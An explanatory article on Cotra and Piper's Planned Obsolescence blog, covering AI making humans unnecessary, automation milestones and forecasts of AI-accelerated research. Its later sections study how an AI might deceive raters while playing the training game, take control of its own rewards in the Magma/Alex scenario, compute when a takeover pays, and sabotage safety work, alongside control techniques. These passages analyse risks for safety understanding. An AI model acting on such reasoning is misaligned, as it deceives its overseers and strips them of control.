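# Planned Obsolescence: Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper on AI that makes humans unnecessary

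## The blog and its central claim

Planned Obsolescence is a blog about the future of artificial intelligence that Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper started in 2023. It deals with a possible future in which AI systems do the important work and make the important decisions. Humans would then be obsolete, meaning that their work and decisions would no longer improve results, so firms and states would gain nothing by relying on them. This would happen if AI systems became better and cheaper than the people they work alongside, even if no system rebelled.

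### The authors and their audience

In 2023 Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and Piper was a journalist at Vox. Cotra was known for Biological Anchors, a report that forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra worked on the report in 2019 and early 2020, and based the forecast partly on comparisons between artificial neural networks and the human brain.

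In late March 2023 Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, how much the conversation about AI had changed in the three years since she wrote her report. She had written it for reviewers who doubted that such drastic change was plausible within a couple of decades. By 2023 journalists were asking her whether an AI with an IQ of 95 meant the world would end in a couple of years, and she was urging caution because the system had seen far more IQ tests than any person.

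Cotra and Piper wanted the blog to reach readers beyond the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people already worried about AI exchange ideas. In their announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, they explained that much of their thinking was either unwritten or buried in long technical reports.

Cotra and Piper launched the blog with seven posts. Only the first, "What we're doing here", is about the blog's purpose. Although the blog is named for the worry that AI will make humans unnecessary, most of the other posts deal with alignment, the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers or users intend. "'Aligned' shouldn't be a synonym for 'good'" distinguishes alignment from good results for the world. For example, a system that raises a search company's advertising revenue just as its managers wish is aligned with them, regardless of how the advertisements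 affect everyone else. "Situational awareness" is about a model's knowledge that it is a model, who trains it and what the trainers hope to see. "Playing the training game", "Training AIs to help us align AIs" and "Alignment researchers disagree a lot" are also about alignment, and "The ethics of AI red-teaming" discusses provoking AI systems into bad behaviour in order to study it. Several of these posts are motivated by the fear of rogue AI, a system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and outside their control.

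Each post came with an audio version in a synthetic copy of the author's voice, and an apology for any stiltedness ("it's learning!"). Cotra and Piper had hoped to publish many posts. In the fourteenth audio episode, *Scale, schlep, and systems*, they credited the startling progress of language models both to larger models and to "schlep", the tedious engineering that turns a model into a usable product. It came out on 10 October 2023 and was the last post of the year. In 2024 the blog published two guest posts by Luca Righetti, both about whether developers' tests for dangerous capabilities were demanding or clear enough.

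In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence moved to Substack as an occasional newsletter, with Cotra as its only named editor. Cotra led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, and now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

### What is planned about it

In industry, planned obsolescence means designing a product to wear out or look dated early so that customers replace it sooner. Cotra and Piper apply the phrase to people. Ghost, the platform that hosted the blog, lists *Planned Obsolescence* with the tagline "Thinking ahead to a future where AI decides everything".

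The pun fits only loosely, because a manufacturer who shortens a phone's life wants the phone to become useless and profits when it does. AI developers say they want something different, though fairly similar. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Intelligence Curse*, by other writers, attributes similar ambitions to Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Google.

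OpenAI's definition leaves some room for people to remain useful. It covers "most" work rather than all of it, and a system could do a job better than a person but cost more. "Economically valuable work" plainly includes management, but it is a stretch to include voting or governing. A company that met this definition would have made a great deal of human labour poor value for money, though people might still find plenty to do in the remaining work. "Planned" is therefore fair in the sense that developers are deliberately building something that would foreseeably make people obsolete.

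The word "planned" fits better inside the AI industry, where some of the people planning the automation would be replaced by it. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI companies were already trying to automate as much of their own research as they could. She expected chip factories and their equipment makers to join the push to automate as soon as AI systems could handle every part of the work.

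Human loss of control is not part of OpenAI's definition, and it needs an argument of its own.

### The competition argument

Cotra, in *What we're doing here*, gives the blog's purpose as thinking in advance about a future where AI might make "all the most important decisions". Reconstructed from that sentence and from what she and Piper published later, the case for taking such a future seriously has three premises and a conclusion:

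1. AI systems become able to do all the cognitive work that people do, including planning and management.
2. They do it faster and more cheaply.
3. Firms and states that let AI systems decide outdo those that keep people in the decision.
4. So human decisions stop mattering, even where people still formally hold the office of director, minister or general.

In 2023, Cotra and Piper treated it as an open question whether AI systems can do all cognitive work. They wrote in *The costs of caution* that both the hopes and the fears about AI rest on the belief that it "may be possible" to build minds that can do everything people can and much more. Cotra gave a reason for her uncertainty in an interview that March. Filling in forms on a website might take twenty small steps, and a person gets each one right about 99.99% of the time. She estimated that the models of the day were right roughly 80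 or 90% of the time on many tasks. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a person completes all twenty steps 99.8% of the time, a model at 90% about 12% of the time, and a model at 80% about 1% of the time. A system could therefore excel at calculus exams and still be hopeless as an office assistant. She thought transformative capabilities might be a few years away, or fifteen or more, with a smaller chance that the whole approach would stop making progress.

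By January 2026, the weaknesses Cotra listed had narrowed to learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. She also thought it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could keep their own industry running with no people alive. Some informed people reject this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee held that it might never happen. Cotra's prediction covers mines and power plants as well as desk work, so one could agree with Lee about robots and still accept that AI will do the planning.

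The premise about competition is the one that links what AI can do to who holds power, and other writers have explained it at more length. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives a useful example of how humans might hand over control. A company's AI spends a year producing targeted advertisements from detailed human descriptions. The managers then notice that it is more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on what worked before. They drop a step that is no longer useful, without ever deciding to give up control. In the paper's account, companies or countries that resist this trend "will simply be outcompeted".

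*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explicitly describes this pressure. People and firms may want to keep some discretion, but rivals who accept no such limit can force them to give it up. The paper treats this as one route to "AI takeover", which is a confusing label because the term usually means AI systems gaining decisive power over humanity against its will, while these people and firms hand over decisions deliberately, even if reluctantly.

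An invented example illustrates the mechanism. Two online retailers, Alder and Birch, license the same AI system to choose stock and set prices. Each company faces 1,000 of these decisions a month, and a decision left to the AI earns $100 on average. Birch leaves every decision to the AI and makes $100,000. Alder's managers review every recommendation and overrule one in ten. Their own choices earn only $60 on average, because the AI has learned from far more sales data than they have. This costs Alder $4,000, and the managers' time costs another $10,000, so Alder makes $86,000. Birch can use the extra $14,000 to lower its prices. Alder then loses customers, and its owners can either stop the reviews or watch the company shrink. Either way, people make fewer of the market's decisions, even though the AI has followed its instructions throughout.

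More generally, if managers overrule *n* decisions a month and improve each by *g* dollars on average, their review pays for itself only when *n* × *g* is greater than its monthly cost, *c*. Alder's managers make each decision they overrule $40 worse on average, so even free reviews would hurt the company. In chess, human review has already stopped helping. Cotra noted in a later Planned Obsolescence post, from 2026, that a person paired with a chess engine can draw against another engine by deferring to their own engine on every move, which makes the person "pure deadweight".

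However, businesses can stop using human judgement well before it gets that bad. Suppose Alder's managers improve each decision they overrule by $50. They now add $5,000 a month but cost $10,000, so Alder still loses money. To break even, they would have to improve each of those decisions by $100, doubling what it earns. So people may lose their say while they are still right in most of their disagreements with the machine, because checking its decisions costs more than the corrections are worth.

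The same inequality shows where the argument could fail. Managers might review only the few decisions the AI flags as doubtful, which cuts *c*. They might have information the AI lacks, such as that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, which raises *g*. Customers might pay extra for a shop that people run. Or the law might require human review at both companies, so Birch would have no advantage.

In her January 2026 post, Cotra doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. But she was writing about the AI industry, and her reasons were that it is lightly regulated, does not mainly serve consumers and has a culture that likes new technology. Hospitals and courts differ in all three respects. The competition argument is strong for chip design but much weaker for professions that the law reserves to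 people, at least until the law changes.

### Labour, judgement and control

"People need not work", "people need not decide" and "people are no longer in charge" are separate claims. They are easy to conflate, but evidence for one may give little support to the next.

If human labour is unnecessary, output does not fall when people stop working. People do not necessarily lose power through that alone. For example, a landlord who lives on rent does no work for it but can still sell the building.

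If human judgement is unnecessary, people who overrule the AI get results that are no better by their own standards. Birch's owners are in this position, and it has made them richer. They no longer choose the stock, but they chose to run a shop and can close it whenever they like.

Losing control means people could not change the course of events even if they wanted to. This can happen while their labour is still needed. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while depending on people for key physical tasks. People may also keep control after their labour and judgement have both become worthless. In her later 2026 post, which sets out six milestones of automation, Cotra imagines every country relying wholly on an automated military, and writes that AI systems could then take over trivially "if they wanted to". Whether they would do so depends on how well aligned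 they are.

Competition might still take control away from people even if no AI wants it. Suppose Birch's owners decide, out of decency, to pay their suppliers more than the going rate. This is a choice about the company's purpose, and better sales data cannot show it to be a mistake. But it raises costs, and Alder, which has also automated by now, can undercut them. In a tight enough market, firms can fail because of unusual aims as well as bad methods. That was true long before AI, though, and owners with comfortable margins have always been able to act on a fair number of their preferences. Competition between firms seems to be a good reason to expect that people will stop making operational decisions, but a weaker reason to expect that they will lose the power to set goals.

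States are in a harder position. The owners of a bankrupt shop keep their votes and the protection of the courts, but the people of a country that loses a war may lose both. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that the pressure to let AI decide is perhaps strongest in military applications, and a general who insists on approving every strike is in Alder's position with far more to lose. A government can order Alder and Birch to keep their human reviewers and punish either one for cheating. Governments have no comparable authority above them, so they would have to agree on such a rule and find a way to check that the others followed it.

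## How humans would become unnecessary, and how to measure it

Competition can displace people only once AI systems work better or more cheaply than they do. In 2023, Cotra and Piper thought this might happen quickly because AI could help build better AI. *AIs accelerating AI research* describes researchers who delegate some work to existing models, which helps them design the next models faster, and who can then delegate more.

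This loop would not have to wait for new chip factories. The research organisation Forethought points out that better training methods and network designs make models more capable on hardware companies already own. In *Scale, schlep, and systems*, Cotra and Piper expected scale and schlep to improve rapidly. Much of the schlep is programming, which AI systems have since learned to do well.

*Could AI accelerate economic growth?*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence post, applied the idea to the wider economy. Economists such as Bryan Caplan doubted that any single technology would add even one percentage point to annual growth. The post accepted this for GPT-4, predicting a one-time gain in output. But growth has sped up before, from below 0.1% a year in the distant past to about 1% around 1800 and 3% in recent decades. The post attributed this to the increase in people working on innovation. About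 20 million people now do research and development, perhaps 1,000 times as many as two thousand years ago.

AI could multiply that effort again, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. The author estimated that the chips needed to train a hypothetical GPT-8 could then run about 3 billion tasks at once, and guessed that AI this powerful would raise the world's innovative effort more than 100-fold. The author notes in a footnote that some research also requires physical work, which could limit the effect considerably unless AI systems also design and operate capable robots.

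### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

None of this told readers how to recognise when people had become unnecessary. In January 2026 Cotra said she would call AI research fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a figure she admitted was arbitrary. By April she thought the choice of definition mattered a lot, since it could double or triple the forecast timeline of someone who expected powerful AI within a few years. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) therefore set out three thresholds that apply to any sector.

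A sector reaches **adequacy** when machines can first keep it producing at all without humans. Farming has never reached it. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised yields enormously, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000.

**Parity** is the first point when removing the AIs would hurt a sector more than removing all the humans. People may still be better at many important tasks at that point.

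**Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the humans would raise productivity. Cotra's example is chess, where a human partner already reduces the number of games won per dollar.

In an invented example, a sector produces 100 units with humans and AIs working together. At adequacy, it might still produce 5 units if the humans left. At parity, it might produce 40 without the humans and 30 without the AIs. At supremacy, it would produce 102 without the humans, so employing them reduces output by 2 units.

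The losses at parity, 60 and 70, add up to 130 because both include the 30 units that the AIs and humans can produce only by working together. The AIs can produce 40 units alone and the humans 30, and the other 30 disappear whichever group leaves. The two losses can also add up to less than 100. If two clerks could each clear the day's post alone, losing either one would not reduce the amount cleared.

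In this example, parity also falls short of human obsolescence. Employers would lose 60% of their output without people, so they have good reason to keep some of them. Cotra's January test would require at least 75 units to remain, which is why she describes it as somewhat beyond parity. Supremacy is the threshold that matches obsolescence, but it compares employing everyone with employing nobody. If a few experts account for most of the 60 units lost without people, the rest of the workforce could become unnecessary long before the sector reaches supremacy.

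Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the others, which gives six milestones. The sectors are AI research and AI production, and the latter includes chips, the factories that make them, the makers of factory equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems.

In April she thought AI research was very close to adequacy and would reach it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy no more than one after that, because by then millions of AIs would be doing the research instead of thousands of people. If each step takes the longest she allowed, parity comes in about 2030 and supremacy in about 2031. For production, the Planned Obsolescence post describes an order of events more than a timetable. The AIs that emerge from the research stage would learn physical skills from far less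 data than current systems need, and the remaining work would mainly be building enough robots and putting them to use.

### What Anthropic's acceleration implies

No company is going to remove all its researchers to test whether AIs can do the work without them. Cotra expects the first adequate systems to go unnoticed, since nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely manage it. Outsiders have to infer from the speed of research whether AIs could do it alone.

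The best evidence so far concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

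The public evidence for this is mostly a composite of benchmark scores. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's news report on the study, the composite for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

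Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, so like other readers she had to take the doubling largely on trust.

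In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated in three steps how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double.

The first separates algorithms from hardware. Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all the extra growth. Suppose algorithms used to supply a fraction *s* of total growth. To double total growth, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/*s*, which is 3 if *s* is one half and 2.5 if *s* is two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

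In the second step, she assumes that researchers' labour, *L*, and the computing power available for experiments, *C*, matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

If AI speeds up only the labour, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives her range of 4 to 9. This range assumes that labour and compute matter equally. It would be about 3 to 5 if labour mattered twice as much as compute, and 8 to 27 if labour mattered half as much.

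The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI must be multiplying labour by about 10. She compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because large teams are less efficient.

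Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12, and Cotra thinks the two numbers line up surprisingly well. But their agreement is weak support. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 12 comes from informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack, where employees voted with emoji on how much faster they did their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little information about risk, partly because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

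Cotra's figure could also have been very different. If AI caused all the acceleration, applying the first two steps to METR's low value of 1.3 gives a labour multiplier between 2 and 3, and applying them to its high value of 3 gives one between 16 and 25. A poll result of 5 or 20 would have fitted that range equally well.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how far AI research is from parity. If AIs multiply labour by 10, removing them would cut algorithmic progress to 1/√10 of its present rate, or about 32%. AI research reaches parity when AIs alone could sustain more than 32% of the present rate. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". So AI can make researchers far more productive while AI research remains below parity, and possibly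 below adequacy.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra then extended the trend with an inference she calls naive, quoted at length in Häggström (2026), *Crunch time is now more than ever*. About a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on research to nearly doubling its pace. At the new pace, another year's worth would take six months and double the speed again. The next doubling would take three months, and the one after that six weeks. Since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months, extreme superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any person, would arrive within a year. Cotra accepts that software efficiency must have a ceiling, but expects it to be very far from where AI is now.

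The series adds up to a year only if every doubling of speed takes the same amount of progress. If each doubling takes twice as much progress as the one before, each lasts a year. Research would then run at 16 times the old rate after three years, which is still drastic but leaves much more time to respond. A single doubling isn't enough to distinguish these two paths.

The starting point may also be too high. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. Compute for experiments could also become a harder limit than the formula allows. In the formula, enough labour always makes up for scarce compute, but in practice a researcher with ten new ideas may have to wait for chips to test them. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would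 prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check this finding.

Other forecasters reached slightly later dates using several methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated AI's own contribution at 1.7 times the historical pace. They asked when a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers with no AI, which is a slightly stricter standard than Cotra's parity. They got mid-2028 by extrapolating the staff's own estimates, the second half of 2027 by extending the recent pace of progress without further acceleration, and a median of February 2027 from their own model. All of them now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, about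 three years earlier than Cotra's April guess for parity.

The METR study was the largest single influence on these forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But recent progress has been surprisingly fast. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Superintelligence within a year seems possible enough to plan for, but there is too little public evidence to expect it by default.

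### From AI research to everything else

A company could automate its research and still need electricians. Cotra expects automation to spread to the rest of the economy because AIs produced by automated research would learn new skills very quickly, including those needed for mining, electrical engineering and chip manufacture. She argues that supremacy in AI production would require such a wide range of skills that people would be "worse than useless" at practically any physical goal with a measurable outcome.

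Some evidence suggests that progress extends beyond coding. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models. Even so, a freelance agency with no people would have to find its own clients, work out what they wanted, and notice and repair the 59% of projects that fell short.

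High scores have not always led to economic change, either. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations. Models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but AI's effects on the economy remained small.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation for this gap. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Normal Tech's *What will be left for us to work on?* describes four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and finally changes in how organisations work. In programming, for example, people had coding agents before they knew how to use them well. Many first tried "vibe coding", which turned out to be a poor way to develop production software.

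In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed why the outside world might hold AI back. A self-driving car has to encounter failures on real roads before it can learn from them, and people may not want to be test subjects. Cotra answered that companies might postpone this problem by aiming AI mainly at AI and hardware research, earning just enough to keep going, and building things like personal assistants later, when far more capable systems would make it easy. The public would then see slow adoption until quite late. Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if AI companies were giving their systems broad deference, letting them lead teams, make procurement decisions and move large sums of money.

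METR's study found that AI was speeding up research, but not that Anthropic had handed over decisions on this scale. Cotra's answer is also more convincing for research than for production. A company can test a new training method on its own, but new power plants and chip factories need permits, suppliers and years of construction. AI could shorten some of those delays, but probably not all.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation to take longer, with a median date of 2040. He gave that forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, three weeks after METR's study. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median is closer to Cotra's earlier view than it sounds. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) gave five to ten years for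 AI that can sustain itself, which requires only that AI production reach adequacy. Erdil's date is for the automation of all work, so both forecasts could be right. They disagree more sharply about the next two or three years.

Many economists expect humans and machines to remain complements, each making the other more productive. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* recounts a dispute that began in 2021, when Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy predicted that annual growth could reach 30% before the end of the century. The economist Ben Jones, who reviewed the work, found this implausible. He wrote that as technologies improve, we are increasingly "left struggling with what those technologies don't do".

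Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI reduces 90 of them to nothing. The remaining 10 hours still need a person, so the project can go at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. The person's time also becomes more valuable, because the rest of the project depends on it. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Charles Jones, another economist, expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but to have only a modest effect on economic growth for a decade or two.

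Cotra agrees that humans and machines are complements, and her farming example depends on it, but she argues that this need not last. Once AIs can do the remaining 10 hours of work, even badly, the sector has reached adequacy, and further improvement moves it towards supremacy. The economists' argument therefore holds as long as there is some necessary task that machines cannot do, and the dispute is about how long that will be. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. If AIs can acquire it only by working beside people in mines and chip factories, those people could remain indispensable for years after AI companies stop needing human researchers.

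## How the argument differs from fears of rogue AI

The best-known warning about AI has little to do with competition. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would have aims nobody intended, and would kill everyone in pursuing them. In an earlier essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky doubted that existing techniques could achieve even "please don't disassemble literally everyone", and explained that he was not asking for provable safety or a machine with perfect human values.

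Cotra summarised the book's view for 80,000 Hours. On this view, developers at some unpredictable moment find a method that takes AI rather suddenly from its present level to one where people are like mice or ants compared to it. The AI can then transform the physical world almost at once, for example by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves.

In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, Duvenaud (2025) contrasts rogue AI with obsolescence, a "more mundane way we could lose control". He thinks developers are on track to replace people with AI at work and as artists, friends and romantic partners.

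| | Rogue AI | Obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A powerful system has aims its developers did not intend | AI does the work better or more cheaply than people |
| Human choice | People build the system but never agree to give it power | People hand over decisions, often reluctantly, because rivals do |
| Speed | Possibly days or weeks after a breakthrough | Probably years, in many visible steps |
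| Remedy | Solve alignment first, or do not build the system | Laws, ownership and institutions that keep people in charge |

Progress against rogue AI could speed up the handover. A company that cannot trust its AI has a good reason to keep human reviewers, and better alignment takes that reason away.

### What perfect alignment would leave unsolved

Cotra and Piper worry about both rogue AI and human obsolescence. In *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, Cotra writes that a company could have perfectly aligned models sell its customers' private data or censor videos that criticise Xi Jinping, and the models would be fully motivated to do either. Even with perfect alignment, misuse, inequality and honest but disastrous mistakes would remain possible. So would obsolescence, since a firm can replace its managers with an AI that does exactly what the owners want.

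Some early readers thought the distinction was too sharp. They argued that an AI told to raise advertising revenue has to understand that its managers do not want it to manipulate people into clicking on advertisements all day, and that a more powerful AI must understand more about human values to avoid such disasters. On this view, anyone who could make a very powerful AI reliably do what a chief executive meant would have done most of the work of making a good one.

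Others replied that an AI can recognise that people would object to a plan, and drop it, without being fit to run the world. That seems right, and the obsolescence argument requires only that. In that argument, firms give AIs ordinary instructions, such as to cut costs or win customers, and the harm comes from many firms doing this at once.

### How ordinary training could lead to takeover

*Situational awareness* is one of two 2023 posts that explain why misalignment could be hard to detect. In a talk on the same subject, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra gave the example of a model that works out that hired raters are probably comparing its answers, and that they prefer whatever fits their idea of how an AI should act. Models at the time had only the "first inklings" of this awareness, such as knowing they were supposed to call themselves machine-learning models.

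*Playing the training game* describes how a model with such knowledge could behave well because good behaviour earns reward. Suppose a rater marks 100 answers and gets five wrong, each time preferring a confident falsehood to the truth. An honest model earns 95 rewards, while a model that tells the truth except where it expects the rater to be mistaken earns 100. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so it favours the second model, and nobody could tell the two apart from the other 95 answers.

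Cotra had already extended this idea to AI takeover in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She assumed that AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, and that training on human feedback across many kinds of tasks keeps working as models grow, until they can advance science on their own. She also assumed that companies work hard to prevent everyday misbehaviour but take only the most obvious precautions against takeover. If all three assumptions held, she thought takeover was more likely than not. She adopted the ones about racing and precautions to see what would happen without special effort, and did not claim that they were true.

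Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. In the laboratory, Alex earns the most reward by performing well, appearing safe, and misleading people where they will not notice. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on real research. Technology advances so fast that people soon lose track of the details, but they keep rewarding results that look good. Eventually Alex can earn more reward by seizing control of its own rewards and stopping anyone from taking that control back. The same strategy works if Alex has a different goal, because control would give it the freedom and resources to pursue that goal. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex may just learn to be more patient.

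Cotra called the story simplified and expected the real transition to be slower, with more specialised models. The story's last step is arguably its weakest. Training that rewards small deceptions might produce a habit of flattering raters without any plan to overthrow them. Her conclusion holds only if the model pursues reward, or some other goal, flexibly enough to abandon old habits when a better strategy appears.

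If a model is like that, the handover makes it much more dangerous. Suppose it gets a payoff *c* from continuing to behave well, *s* from a successful takeover and *f* from a failed one. With a probability *p* of success, a takeover attempt is worthwhile when

*p* > (*c* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If *c* is 10, *s* is 100 and *f* is 0, the threshold is 10%. In a laboratory where engineers can switch the model off, *p* might be 1%, so the model behaves well. Once firms and armies rely on copies of it for their daily operations, *p* might be 30%, and the model would do better by rebelling even though its motives haven't changed. People handed over those operations because the model had behaved well for years, but *p* was below the threshold throughout that time.

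This makes it useful to know how much authority AI systems already have. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would like AI companies to report the share of changes to their code that AI systems both write and review. A rising share would indicate that the systems are more capable and that people defer to them more.

### Using AI to align AI

*Training AIs to help us align AIs* describes a way to get useful work from models that nobody fully trusts. According to Planned Obsolescence's summary of the post, people who can accurately recognise good alignment work could get a lot of it from their models, even if those models are playing the training game. A model that cares only about reward will do good research as long as good research earns the reward.

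Cotra did not look forward to the situation she expected, in which researchers would constantly double-check whether a model could do damage in the course of its work. They would also agonise over whether to make it a little smarter, and so more dangerous, to speed up the research.

By October 2025, when she recorded her later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra was fairly optimistic. She described using early AI systems to help control and align the next generation, which would then help with the one after. The stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included some version of this. The approach depends on a period of perhaps six months or a year in which AI is good enough to transform safety research but people can still control it. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear it might, there would be no time for that research.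 The approach could also fail if the early systems were very good at improving AI but poor at everything else.

The main difficulty is that a misaligned system would have a reason to sabotage the research. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that AI might be safer to use on other problems, such as defences against engineered diseases. Cotra disagreed, because a system that wanted to take over might want to keep a biological weapon as a threat, and so have a reason to do that job badly too. Checking all of its work would slow everything down, but if people stopped checking, they would be giving it the power to take over. She placed some hope in control techniques, which are methods for safely getting useful work from systems that might be hostile, at least while those systems are not vastly superhuman.

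AI systems can already do some of this research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic chose these failures partly because public benchmarks could measure success, which they can't do for the problem of supervising work that people cannot judge for themselves. The experiment therefore supports the 2023 proposal in cases that meet its condition, but doesn't show how common those cases will be.

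Cotra thought the plan was most likely to fail simply because companies would not put enough effort into it. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them, or 0.1%, to safety because its competitors were close behind. Laws could require more, but regulators would have to decide what counted as safety research, and she thought they lacked the technical expertise to do so.

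Even if the plan succeeds, people would be handing AI a kind of judgement they have particular reason to keep. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of her foundation's grant money went on salaries, and that within a few years most of it might be better spent on AI labour. Researchers who study how to keep AI under human control would then be among the first people it replaced.

### Could aligned AI still leave people powerless?

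*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operators asked. Its starting point is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can flourish while serving people less and less. An AI that increases a company's profits may be perfectly aligned with the company, but that doesn't ensure that the economy serves people.

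*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument about states. Its title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments that live on oil revenue to neglect their citizens, whose work they do not need. Drago and Laine expect automation to move through organisations from the bottom to the top, until even exceptional talent no longer helps anyone rise. Capital, natural resources and control over AI would then matter overwhelmingly more than people. In their account, the danger comes mainly from the people who own and control the machines, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the owners may eventually lose their influence too.

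Suppose a state collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. After automation it collects $200 billion, but only $5 billion comes from wages. The government can now afford to treat its citizens far better than before, but a general strike would threaten only 2.5% of its revenue, down from 70%.

The citizens would lose something only if their rights depended on their usefulness. Pensioners vote and collect their pensions without working, and shareholders can dismiss the managers of companies they have never visited. So the argument needs some reason why law and ownership would stop protecting people whose work is no longer needed.

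One reason is that these groups have allies. Pensioners live among workers, officials and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and whose cooperation the government needs. If nobody's work mattered, a government could ignore everyone. Automated police and soldiers would also remove a check on tyranny, since human ones may refuse to fire on a crowd. But governments are restrained by more than their dependence on people. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Automated police could even protect rights more reliably than people do, if they were aligned with the law and not just with whoever gave the orders.

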